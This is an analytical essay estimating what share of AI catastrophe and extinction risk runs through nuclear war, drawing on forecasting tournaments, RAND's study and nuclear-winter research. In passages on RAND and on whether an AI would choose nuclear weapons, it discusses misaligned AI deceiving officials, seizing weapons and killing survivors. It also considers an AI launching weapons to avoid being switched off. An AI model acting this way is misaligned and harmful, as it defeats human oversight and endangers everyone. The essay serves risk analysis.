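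Multiplying the median estimates for each link understates the chain's expected probability. If a link's probability is equally likely to be half or double its median, its average is higher than the median, since doubling 10% adds ten points while halving it removes only five. Over five such links, the average product can be about three times the product of the medians, though somewhat less in practice because no probability can exceed 100%. If the figures in the worked chain are medians, an expected probability nearer 0.5% than 0.15% would be reasonable. Estimators can avoid this bias by multiplying averages instead, as long as the errors in the links are independent.

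There is also a bias in the other direction, because people tend to judge vivid stories, such as one about a false alarm and a hurried president, more probable than they are. Breaking the story into links makes them notice how many things have to go wrong. One check is to estimate two neighbouring links together, for instance the chance that a crisis ends in a large exchange, and compare the result with the product of the two separate estimates. In the worked chain that product is 2.5%, so someone whose direct estimate is 10% has set at least one of the links too low or the direct estimate too high.

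### Routes missing from the list

A sum over nuclear routes can include only the routes someone has thought of. Barrett and Baum added catch-all branches to their tree, such as "other seed AI" and "other failure", to cover the rest. These branches keep the tree logically complete, but their probabilities would be guesses about events nobody has described. The guesses could matter a great deal, because "other" had the highest median of any option in the 2020 survey of AI researchers.

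The effect of missing routes on the nuclear share, *s*, depends on how the estimator gets the denominator. If the estimator divides a sum of nuclear chains by a general forecast of AI catastrophe, *s* will be too low, because the numerator omits unknown nuclear routes while the forecast is meant to cover every route. If the estimator builds the denominator from chains as well, forgotten non-nuclear routes push *s* up while forgotten nuclear routes push it down, so the overall bias could go either way.

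Unlisted routes could change the answer even if they were not very likely. With an AI risk of 2.13%, the worked chain accounts for 7% of the risk. Other nuclear routes with a combined probability of 0.38%, about two and a half times that of the chain, would raise the nuclear share to 25%.

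## Moving from the share of catastrophes to the share of extinctions

A nuclear war could kill a billion people, which would meet the 10% threshold for a catastrophe, and still leave seven billion alive. Judging by the 2022 tournament's forecasts, an AI catastrophe seems more likely than a nuclear one to cause extinction, so the nuclear share is smaller for extinctions than for catastrophes.

Dividing the tournament's median forecasts of extinction by its medians for catastrophe gives the size of the gap. On the superforecasters' figures for 2100, extinction is about 1.9% as likely as catastrophe for nuclear weapons and 18% for AI. On the experts' figures, the ratios are 6.9% and 25%. Almost any extinction would also be a catastrophe, so each ratio is roughly the chance that a catastrophe of that kind ends humanity. (A slow fall in births could end humanity without ever killing a tenth of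 it in five years, but few people forecast that.)

### Converting one share into the other

To get from the catastrophe share to the extinction share, an estimator multiplies by the ratio for nuclear weapons and divides by the ratio for AI:

*s* for extinction = *s* for catastrophe × P(extinction given nuclear catastrophe) / P(extinction given AI catastrophe)

If AI causes a quarter of nuclear catastrophes, as in the earlier example, *s* for catastrophe is 47% on the superforecasters' medians and 17% on the experts'. Converting these to shares of extinction gives about 5% for both the superforecasters (47 × 1.9 / 18) and the experts (17 × 6.9 / 25), which matches the earlier result for extinction.

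The superforecasters' medians also imply that about a third of non-nuclear AI catastrophes would end in extinction. Of every 100 AI catastrophes, 47 are nuclear, and fewer than one of those ends in extinction. Since 18 of the 100 end in extinction, about 17 of the 53 non-nuclear ones must. The corresponding share is 29% on the experts' medians. Anyone who thinks engineered diseases and AI takeovers would end humanity much less often than that must disagree with at least one of the inputs.

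The conversion assumes that nuclear wars caused by AI are as likely to end in extinction as other nuclear wars. If they are instead five times as likely to, and the forecasts of total nuclear extinction risk stay the same, AI causes 62.5% of nuclear extinctions rather than 25%, and *s* for extinction rises to about 12% for both groups. *s* cannot exceed the ceilings of 19% and 18% unless the nuclear forecast is higher or the AI forecast is lower.

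The nuclear ratio varies widely between groups and dates. Each ratio in the table is the Forecasting Research Institute's published median for extinction divided by its median for catastrophe.

| Nuclear extinction as a percentage of nuclear catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear specialists | 2% | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| Specialists in other fields | 0.7% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
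| Generalists in existential risk | 3% | 5.5% | 9.7% |
| The public | 25% | 17% | 20% |

The percentage format may have strongly affected the public's ratios. One explanation for the rise over time in the other rows is that a war in 2029 would leave little time for humanity to die out by 2030, whereas a deadline of 2100 cuts off far fewer cases. Forecasters may also have expected later wars to be worse, although the superforecasters' medians showed only a small build-up, from 12,700 warheads in 2024 to 13,500 in 2040 and from nine nuclear states to eleven by 2050.

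Arsenals could still change more than that. A commenter on the forum post *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* pointed out that the world had over 70,000 warheads during the Cold War and might again, or might build different kinds. The post's author agreed to clarify that its conclusion was about present arsenals.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Forecasts give a probability of extinction without showing how it would happen. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers tried to work out how it could happen. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it, as one of them, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, and asked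 whether an AI could cause it, not whether it would try. They gave no probabilities because they doubted that such forecasts help policymakers.

The team examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. It considered three ways AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government might give AI a role in deciding whether to use them. An AI might deceive the people involved in that decision with political messages or doctored technical data. Or it might take control of the weapons without authorization, probably through computer networks. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, the team found "no plausible way" for AI to overcome existing constraints and cause extinction by these means.

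Vermeer argues that even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive and could in time rebuild the population. People live in too many places for the blasts to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Even if the AI aimed for the places with the most to burn, the fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

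The team judged disease to be a greater extinction threat than nuclear weapons. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with a lethality close to 100%, and that an AI could spread it quickly around the world. The main difficulty would be infecting communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not say whether this was likely to cause extinction, but would not rule it out.

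The team thought people could adapt to any warming from carbon dioxide, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for centuries or longer, and a few hundred megatons of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, though they were unsure what an AI would contribute to it.

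In all three cases the AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep running after its human maintainers had died. The team concluded that none of this could happen by accident.

That conclusion matters more for the nuclear share than the finding about warheads does. In most of the nuclear routes, nobody is trying to end humanity. A president who believes a false alarm wants to save a country, and a state that bombs a rival's data centre wants to avoid defeat. If RAND's team is right, these routes could account for many catastrophes and almost no extinctions, leaving misaligned AI and the rare person who wants everyone dead as the main sources of extinction risk. The assumption of equal deadliness would then overstate the extinction risk from most AI-caused nuclear wars and understate it for the few that carry nearly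 all of it.

The study does not show that the forecasters' ratios are wrong, because "probably not enough" is compatible with a 1.9% chance of extinction after a nuclear catastrophe, and arguably with 6.9%.

### Nuclear winter and the survivors

The Forecasting Research Institute collected published estimates of the risk of nuclear extinction over roughly a century. They range from 0.005% to 1.58%, a factor of about 300, though they cover slightly different outcomes. A large part of the dispute is about nuclear winter.

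The tournament's participants disagreed about whether to trust the climate models at all. Some asked how well soot from volcanic eruptions represents soot from burning cities. One team noted that most research on nuclear winter seemed to come from people who had campaigned for arms control, but could not tell whether frightening models had led them to campaign or their campaigning had led to the models.

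Ross finds a similar split among scientists, largely by employer. Studies generally find that the planet would cool substantially if city fires lifted large amounts of soot into the upper atmosphere, but they differ on how much soot would get there. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the American laboratories that design nuclear weapons mostly don't. Ross is openly more suspicious of the laboratories, which benefit from spending on nuclear weapons. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, records complaints about both sides. Other scientists cannot easily get the data and code behind a well-known sceptical study from Los Alamos, and critics accuse the leading university group of assuming the worst. Estimates of how easily modern cities burn range from low enough to rule out nuclear winter to high enough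 to guarantee it.

There is also less independent evidence than there are papers, because many papers reuse the same few climate simulations. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (August 2026) takes its two main cases from earlier work: 5 million tonnes of soot after a war between India and Pakistan, and 150 million after one between the United States and Russia. (It estimates that the regional war would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths, a real harm but a small one compared with extinction.) Papers that start from the same 150 million tonnes are not independent evidence for that figure. The National Academies want several groups to run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists routinely do for global warming, but Jehn reports that nobody has yet done this for nuclear winter. A United Nations panel is due to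 report in 2027.

Hunger would probably kill more people than cold. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues that over two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over five billion after one between Russia and the United States. As Jehn explains, that estimate assumes that international food trade stops and that people adapt very little. Temperatures would be lowest two or three years after the war, but the world stores only enough food for about nine months. Other researchers think that continued trade and a rapid switch to hardier crops, seaweed and food from bioreactors could prevent many of the famine deaths, and perhaps all of them. This would require a lot of cooperation from countries that had just been through a nuclear war.

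Even five billion deaths would leave about three billion people, and that number would have to fall by a factor of 600,000 to reach the tournament's threshold of 5,000. A worse war might not close much of this gap. The National Academies note that extra soot may have less and less effect once the smoke is thick enough. Remote islands offer some refuge, though Jehn also cites work on how badly losing imported fuel and medicine would hurt them.

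The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* is much more pessimistic. It describes up to 180 million tons of soot and a famine comparable to the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. But even it predicts only that most humans would die, and some researchers whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites believe that a few human populations could survive an impact of that size.

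The optimistic case is weakest over the longer term. Most of the simulations stop after 15 to 20 years. The National Academies say that the oceans might stay cold for decades after the smoke clears, and that spreading ice could reflect enough sunlight to cause lasting ice-age conditions. Their study left out radioactive fallout.

Settling the dispute about soot would change the catastrophe share as well as the extinction share, because few nuclear wars would kill a tenth of humanity if cities burn poorly. The ratios of 1.9% and 6.9% apply to wars that have already killed more than 800 million people, and most such wars presumably involve a severe winter. The two ratios therefore more likely differ because of disagreement about whether any survivors could keep growing or catching food through the worst years, and for how long.

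### Could a hostile AI kill the survivors?

If an AI started the war, the survivors might not be left alone to recover. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) argues that RAND's team tested the wrong thing. Conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could end humanity later, by any method and over any period. A nuclear war that left three billion people hungry and few governments working would be more than enough for an AI to take control.

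This is a good objection to RAND's conclusion about AI, but it is a weaker reason to raise the nuclear share. An AI able to hunt down three billion survivors might well have been able to defeat eight billion people without a war. In that case, the extinction counts as AI-caused but not as nuclear under the but-for test. It counts as both only if the AI needed the war to break human resistance. The AI would also have to keep itself running through a nuclear winter, one of the capabilities RAND's team thought essential.

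Some such cases surely belong in the estimate. Suppose nuclear weapons are decisive in one AI-caused extinction out of ten, so that *s* is 10%. The probability of such an extinction is then 0.038% on the superforecasters' medians and 0.3% on the experts', in each case about half of the total nuclear extinction risk the group forecast. An *s* of 10% therefore fits the tournament's figures only if AI causes about half of all nuclear extinctions. Someone who thinks only a deliberate killer could kill the survivors of a nuclear war might find half too low.

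### Disasters that a war makes possible

ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would badly weaken the world's ability to respond to other threats. RAND's team made the same point about any event that leaves a small and isolated population, according to The Sociable. They also thought a combination of methods could cause extinction even if each would fail alone. An engineered pathogen would not have to kill 99% of people if nuclear weapons destroyed the places where the survivors had gathered. An all-out war might also lead states to release secret biological weapons just as hospitals and laboratories were failing.

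The tournament's nuclear forecast may leave these deaths out. It had a one-year window, so a plague that killed the last survivors twenty years after a war would probably not have counted.

Natural threats add little. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that the natural risk of extinction is below one in 870,000 a year. If a ruined civilisation were a hundred times as vulnerable for a whole century, natural disasters would drive it extinct in about 1% of cases. Adding this 1% to the superforecasters' 1.9% would raise *s* for extinction from 5% to about 8%. The hundredfold increase is a guess, and another researcher has warned that we can learn little from the historical record about a civilisation as interconnected as today's.

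Threats from people could add much more. If the combined indirect effects made extinction after a nuclear war ten times as likely as the superforecasters' medians imply, a nuclear catastrophe would end humanity about 19% of the time. That is roughly the same as their figure for an AI catastrophe. The nuclear share of AI extinctions would then be about 34%, assuming other AI risks stayed the same.

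But the same reasoning suggests that non-nuclear AI catastrophes might be deadlier too, since an engineered epidemic that killed three billion people would also leave the survivors weak and governments broken. The nuclear share rises only if war does more of this kind of damage than the alternatives. It may, because war destroys factories, ports and power stations as well as people. On the other hand, a war that destroyed chip factories and data centres could delay the most dangerous AI systems by decades. No published study appears to have estimated the size of these effects, and the tenfold increase only illustrates how much they could matter.

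### Collapse without recovery

Humanity could survive a nuclear war and never regain what it had lost. ÓhÉigeartaigh counts that as an existential catastrophe, and Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects a definition limited to extinction. On this view, the conversion is too narrow because it counts only extinction. The 0.074% would exclude a war that left ten million farmers with no prospect of rebuilding an industrial society.

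The broader definition brings in more nuclear cases, but also permanent dictatorship and permanent loss of control to AI. On the superforecasters' figures, with AI behind a quarter of nuclear catastrophes, the chance of an AI-caused nuclear catastrophe is 1%. If 3% of those led to a collapse without recovery, the nuclear share would rise from 5% to 12%. But if permanent loss of control without extinction had a probability of 0.6%, also an invented figure, the share would fall back to 5%.

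A collapse might also be temporary, since several billion survivors would still have libraries and scrap metal, and some would remember how things worked. Vermeer expects that even a few thousand people could eventually restore the population, though rebuilding an industrial economy would be harder.

The world could permanently lose most of its potential after a nuclear war, even if the economy recovered within a century. If the war destroyed the economies of one alliance, a surviving rival might build AGI unopposed and use it to make its rule permanent. To count this as nuclear risk, an estimator has to believe that the rival would not have won the race to AGI without the war.

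### Whether an AI would choose nuclear weapons

A misaligned AI that still depends on human infrastructure has a reason to avoid nuclear war. Jehn cites studies that project long blackouts and a steep fall in industrial output in the countries hit, and less renewable energy during the nuclear winter that follows. A pathogen kills people but leaves data centres, mines and factories standing, so it would suit an AI that wanted to remove humans and keep its hardware intact better than nuclear war would.

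This consideration matters mainly for deliberate extermination, which accounts for nearly all of the nuclear extinction risk if RAND's team is right. It hardly affects the risk from false alarms or from wars between frightened states, because no AI is choosing a weapon in those cases. It could therefore reduce the extinction share a good deal while barely changing the catastrophe share.

Disease has the same drawback to some extent, because power stations and data centres need people to maintain them. The Sociable reports that RAND's team expected the infrastructure AI now depends on to shut down once enough people had died. An AI with robots that could maintain and rebuild its hardware would lose less from a war, and might accept the damage if its opponents were about to switch it off. It could also use a few nuclear weapons, or only threaten to, and keep most of its infrastructure. But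 a few explosions would fall far short of causing extinction, so the AI would need some other way to kill the survivors.

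## Combining the estimates and judging how far to trust them

The methods so far have given values of *s* from zero to almost 80%, and averaging them would mean very little. Some are shares of catastrophes and others are shares of extinctions. Some are only upper bounds on *s*. The worked chain covers a single route, so its 1% to 7% is closer to a lower bound.

To get one range, an estimator can keep only the results for one outcome and recompute *s* with high and low values of each uncertain input. For catastrophes by 2100, those inputs are the reverse share (*r*) and the ratio of nuclear risk to AI risk. Nobody has measured *r*, so this example assumes it lies between 5% and 50%. *s* then lies between 3% and 33% with the specialists' medians from the 2022 tournament, and between 9% and 94% with the superforecasters' medians.

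A share of 94% would leave all the non-nuclear routes with a combined risk of only 0.13%. An estimator who thinks these routes carry at least half of the AI risk can cap the range at 50%, leaving 3% to 50% for the two groups together. The 13% calculated from the 2020 survey falls inside that range, but this is weak confirmation because the 13% also depends on invented inputs and refers to existential catastrophes.

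### Pooling several people's answers

A group's answers have to become one number before anyone can use them this way. Suppose five people give these (made-up) probabilities:

| Forecaster | AI catastrophe | AI-caused nuclear catastrophe | Own value of *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.05% | 50% |
| B | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 2% | 0.4% | 20% |
| D | 5% | 0.5% | 10% |
| E | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Besides the median and the mean, the estimator can use the geometric mean of odds. This method converts each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), so that 80% becomes 4. It then multiplies the *n* odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back into a probability. One very high answer affects this result less than it affects the mean, but a single zero makes the result zero, so the estimator must either leave B out or replace B's zero with a small number.

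| Method | AI catastrophe | AI-caused nuclear catastrophe | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2% | 0.4% | 20% |
| Mean | 17.6% | 0.99% | 5.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds, without B | 4.4% | 0.45% | 10% |
| Same, with B's zero as one in 100,000 | 3.3% | 0.13% | 4% |
| Same, with B's zero as one in a billion | 3.3% | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| Median of each person's own *s* | – | – | 10% |

The same five people's estimates can therefore give a share of 20% or of less than 1%. B may have thought a nuclear route very unlikely without caring whether that meant one in 100,000 or one in a billion, but the choice between those two numbers changes the share by a factor of six.

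Both medians come from the same person, C, but their ratio (20%) is double the median of the individual shares (10%).

Dividing one mean by the other is the same as averaging the individual shares, weighted by each person's estimate of AI risk. This gives E 91% of the weight. There is a good argument for this weighting, because the share is conditional on AI having caused a catastrophe, which would make the person who expected one more credible. If exactly one of the five is right and nobody knows which, 5.6% is the correct answer. But the result depends almost entirely on whether E deserves to be taken seriously.

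Forecasters disagree about how to pool estimates. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that means mislead when conditional probabilities are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. In the discussion under the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates defended the geometric mean of odds as a default but granted that there was also a reasonable case for simple means. Some evidence supports the median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that pooling the tournament's short-run forecasts by the median improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasters. But this tested forecasts on single questions, and a ratio of two pooled forecasts can be wrong even when each forecast is good.

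A sensible compromise is to publish both the median of the individual shares and the ratio of the means. If the two are far apart, the estimate of nuclear weapons' share of the risk depends on how much the reader trusts the pessimists.

### How widely the tournament's answers spread

The real answers were far more scattered than these five. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion* (Grilo, 2024) analysed the forecasts of extinction by 2100 from all participants, whatever their field. It gives annual risks, which the table converts back into totals for the whole period.

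| | AI extinction | Nuclear extinction | Nuclear divided by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | about 1 in a million | about 1 in 140,000 | 740% |
| Median | 1.0% | 0.10% | 10% |
| 95th percentile | 37% | 4.0% | 11% |

The highest single forecast was about 92% for AI and 50% for nuclear weapons.

At the other extreme, seven of 163 participants gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero, and ten of 161 did so for nuclear extinction. Most of these participants were superforecasters. Grilo calls their answers unreasonable, because nobody can be infinitely confident, and supposes they meant "astronomically low". The table excludes the zero answers.

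Someone who gives zero for nuclear extinction and a positive number for AI has a share *s* of zero, whatever they think about *r*, but someone who gives zero for AI extinction has no share, because the question asks them to suppose something they consider impossible. Leaving out this second group removes the people least worried about AI. If they had written a tiny number instead, some of their shares might have been the highest in the sample.

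For each risk, the highest estimate from the usual pooling methods is about 22 times the lowest. The ratio between the risks depends much less on the method. On Grilo's annual figures, it is 10% with medians and 17% with either means or geometric means of odds.

### What correlated answers do to a ratio

The tendency of the tournament's participants to rate all the risks high or all of them low helps the ratio, because part of each person's general pessimism appears in both numbers and cancels. If σ is the spread of the answers on a logarithmic scale and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of logarithms, then:

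σ²(ratio) = σ²(nuclear) + σ²(AI) − 2ρ × σ(nuclear) × σ(AI)

The Forecasting Research Institute called the correlation high in its announcement but gave no coefficient. Grilo's percentiles allow a rough calculation for several possible coefficients, assuming the logarithms follow a bell curve. The 95th percentile was about 489,000 times the 5th for AI and 5,760 times for nuclear weapons.

| Correlation | 95th percentile of the ratio divided by the 5th |
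|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 million |
| 0.5 | 100,000 |
| 0.9 | 700 |
| 1 | 85 |

If the correlation is above about 0.33, people disagree less about the ratio than about AI risk. The correlation must exceed about 0.76 for them to disagree less about the ratio than about nuclear risk.

Even if the AI and nuclear estimates were perfectly correlated, the share would still vary by a factor of 85, because opinions about AI vary more than opinions about nuclear weapons. A generally pessimistic person will tend to raise the AI estimate more than the nuclear one, which lowers the share.

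Disagreement that is specific to AI does not cancel when *s* is calculated. Ezra Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, described an extreme case in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). In a follow-up study, 22 people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the arguments about AI risk. The concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, and they barely converged. If both groups accepted a 0.05% chance of AI-caused nuclear extinction, *s* would be 0.2% for the concerned group and 50% for the sceptics.

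Much of their dispute was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass humans in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of extinction or a comparably terrible outcome from AI over the next 1,000 years, and the concerned group gave 40%. An estimate of *s* is therefore incomplete without a date.

### Rewarding people for predicting one another

For dates after 2030, the tournament's organisers relied on reciprocal scoring. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes splitting forecasters with strong records into independent groups and paying each person according to how well they predict the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to research the question seriously, each forecaster's best prediction of that median is their own best estimate of the answer.

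Other outcomes are also stable. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who each win a prize if they all give the same forecast of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by being the only one to change their answer. 500 million is the only stable answer if everyone knows that at least one of them will do the serious modelling, and if everyone who does it reaches the same answer.

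In an experiment, forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored against real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group that was not accountable for accuracy. In a second study, panels of superforecasters used the method to rank 13 American policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths.

Asking people to predict each other's answers can miss private knowledge, because a nuclear officer who knows of an unreported flaw in an AI warning system should ignore it when predicting what others will say. Karger and colleagues reply that in a large team, someone else will probably find the same information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. But the tournament had only 14 nuclear specialists, and at the same 10% chance each, all 14 would miss it about 23% of the time.

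Published forecasts could also make later ones converge without any new evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that anyone in a future tournament can predict the others' answers by starting from the 2022 medians. They also doubt that effort makes forecasts of extinction from AI more accurate, since there is so little evidence to find.

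The tournament also produced some evidence of bias. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. This pattern would fit with people looking harder for confirming evidence when nobody can soon prove them wrong. Such bias might justify giving less weight to the highest AI forecasts, which would raise *s*.

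### How the short-run forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. AI had advanced faster than either group expected. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

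| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (long-text comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Other forecasters made the same mistake. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) describes earlier commissioned forecasts in which the true scores were far into the upper tail of the predicted range.

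Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, which gives little reason to trust the experts more. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The experts expected devices that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple prediction that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

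The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk. Past accuracy is therefore no good reason to choose one group's ratio over the other's, and a range for *s* should cover both.

The errors about AI still matter. If the superforecasters put AI extinction risk at half its true level because they expected slow progress, their ceiling on *s* falls from 19% to about 10%. Faster progress could also make AI-caused nuclear war more likely, which would push *s* back up, and we can't tell from test scores which effect is larger.

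### Whether the probabilities are too unreliable to use

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should disregard such numbers altogether. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, or by deriving it from a trusted model. No past event resembles extinction from AI, and no theory of technology and government is as reliable as the physics astronomers use to estimate asteroid risk. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, and their judgments differ enormously. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at 0.12% or less.

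They argue that a good track record doesn't help much, because it hardly reflects a person's skill with rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one who reports it and one who never answers below 1%. Telling them apart reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. A forecaster could overstate every tiny risk by a factor of a thousand and still have an excellent record.

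They also expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens. Their political objection is that a state owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, which a guess does not provide.

The best reply is that decision-makers cannot avoid forecasting. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that policy debates already assume the risks are large enough to matter, usually without saying how large, and that published numbers let people see where they disagree. Hickman, who works at Metaculus and co-wrote the tournament paper, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for rare and unique events can be useful for policy. According to the forum's summary of that work, these probabilities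 let people track who predicts AI progress well, and they complement scenario planning.

The tracking argument works for AI progress, where forecasts can be checked every year, but not for *s*, which nobody can check until after a catastrophe. Karger makes a stronger argument. When a foundation spends nothing on nuclear weapons because it cares only about AI, it is already acting as if *s* were small, and writing the number down at least lets someone object to it. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the related point that if the probabilities are as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor claim, they can't be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary either.

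Narayanan and Kapoor's political objection also applies less to a charitable foundation. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, and a foundation doesn't have to justify its grants as a government must justify a law. But it still has to worry that the numbers are wrong.

### Whether the share is more reliable than the risks behind it

A share can be accurate even when the probabilities used to calculate it are far off. If every forecaster overstates both the AI risk and the AI-caused nuclear risk by a factor of ten, *s* stays the same. General pessimism and a misleading answer format could both cause this kind of error.

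Errors in very small probabilities usually don't fully cancel in *s*, because the numerator is smaller than the denominator and so tends to be distorted more. Suppose the true AI risk is 2% and the true risk of an AI-caused nuclear catastrophe is 0.01%, so *s* is 0.5%. Someone who never answers below 1% would get the AI risk right but overstate the nuclear risk by a factor of 100, putting *s* at 50%. The tournament's participants often went well below 1%, but milder rounding would also bias *s* upwards. Karger admits that nobody yet knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

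Asking people directly for *s* would avoid most of this trouble. The question would be, "If AI has caused a catastrophe, how likely is it that nuclear weapons were involved?" The answers would be numbers like 5% or 30%, which people have some practice estimating. They would still be guesses about an unprecedented event, but no one would have to divide one tiny probability by another.

For now, *s* has to come from a ratio and an assumed *r*. The ratio is probably more trustworthy than either absolute risk, provided the same people forecast both, but the estimate of *s* may not be, because guessing *r* brings back much of the uncertainty that the division removed.

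### Reporting an estimate

An estimate of *s* is useful to other people only if they can see what went into it. A report should give five things:

1. **The outcome and date.** "Extinction by 2100" and "more than 10% of humanity dead within five years, by 2050" are different quantities.
2. **The attribution rule.** Under the but-for rule, the report should also state whether wars that begin from fear of AI count as AI-caused.
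3. **The source.** This includes who answered, in what year, how the estimator pooled the answers and what happened to the zeros.
4. **The range.** One significant figure is enough, and the report should explain where the two ends come from.
5. **The assumption that matters most.** To find it, the estimator varies each input across its plausible range while holding the others fixed, and notes which one moves *s* furthest.

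For extinction by 2100, *s*, the share of AI risk that runs through nuclear weapons, might be between 0.5% and 10%, using the but-for rule and counting wars over AI. The ratio of nuclear to AI risk comes from the 2022 tournament's medians and ranges from 10% for all participants, with the zeros excluded, to 19% for superforecasters. The estimate depends most on the assumption that AI would cause between 5% and 50% of nuclear extinctions. Moving across that range changes *s* tenfold, while the choice of tournament group changes it twofold.

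## How the share affects the division between nuclear-specific and alignment work

A funder deciding where to put the next dollar should weigh the nuclear share *s* according to what alignment can do about the nuclear routes, what nuclear policies achieve and how much other people already spend.

### Which nuclear routes alignment work could close

Alignment work could prevent a misaligned AI from provoking or carrying out nuclear use. It would not directly stop a state from using obedient AI to find a rival's submarines, or from bombing a rival's data centre. Successful alignment work could even make the bombing more likely, because a state might tolerate a rival's AGI project while it expects the system to be hard to control, then attack once the rival learns how to make the system obey.

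Alignment would help with some warning errors. If a model reports its own uncertainty honestly, or engineers can inspect its reasoning, people are more likely to catch a false alarm. But alignment doesn't give a president more time to decide, and a system that speeds up both sides may be doing what its owners want. Alignment also helps with only some kinds of misuse. A developer can train a model to refuse to forge evidence of an attack, but a group that trains its own model for that purpose will want it to comply.

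Alignment coverage, *c*, is the average over these routes, weighted by how much risk each one carries. It is 1 if alignment work reduces nuclear-route risk as well as it reduces other AI risk, and 0 if it doesn't reduce nuclear-route risk at all. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Nuclear route | Coverage | Share of nuclear-route catastrophes | Share of nuclear-route extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
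| Error or haste in warning and command | 0.5 | 30% | 10% |
| Weaker deterrence | 0 | 20% | 5% |
| War to stop a rival's AGI | 0 | 25% | 10% |
| Misuse by people | 0.5 | 5% | 5% |
| Misaligned AI | 1 | 20% | 70% |
| Weighted average, *c* | | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The extinction column assumes RAND's team is right that AI could not end humanity by accident. If so, alignment work covers a larger fraction of the nuclear routes to extinction than of the nuclear routes to catastrophe. The calculations below still use 0.5 for both fractions, to keep the results comparable.

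Researchers could also raise *c* by choosing different projects. The Institute for Security and Technology wants senior decision makers to work with alignment researchers on nuclear command systems. A dollar spent on that work probably covers more of the error route than a dollar spent on aligning commercial chatbots.

### What nuclear policies might achieve

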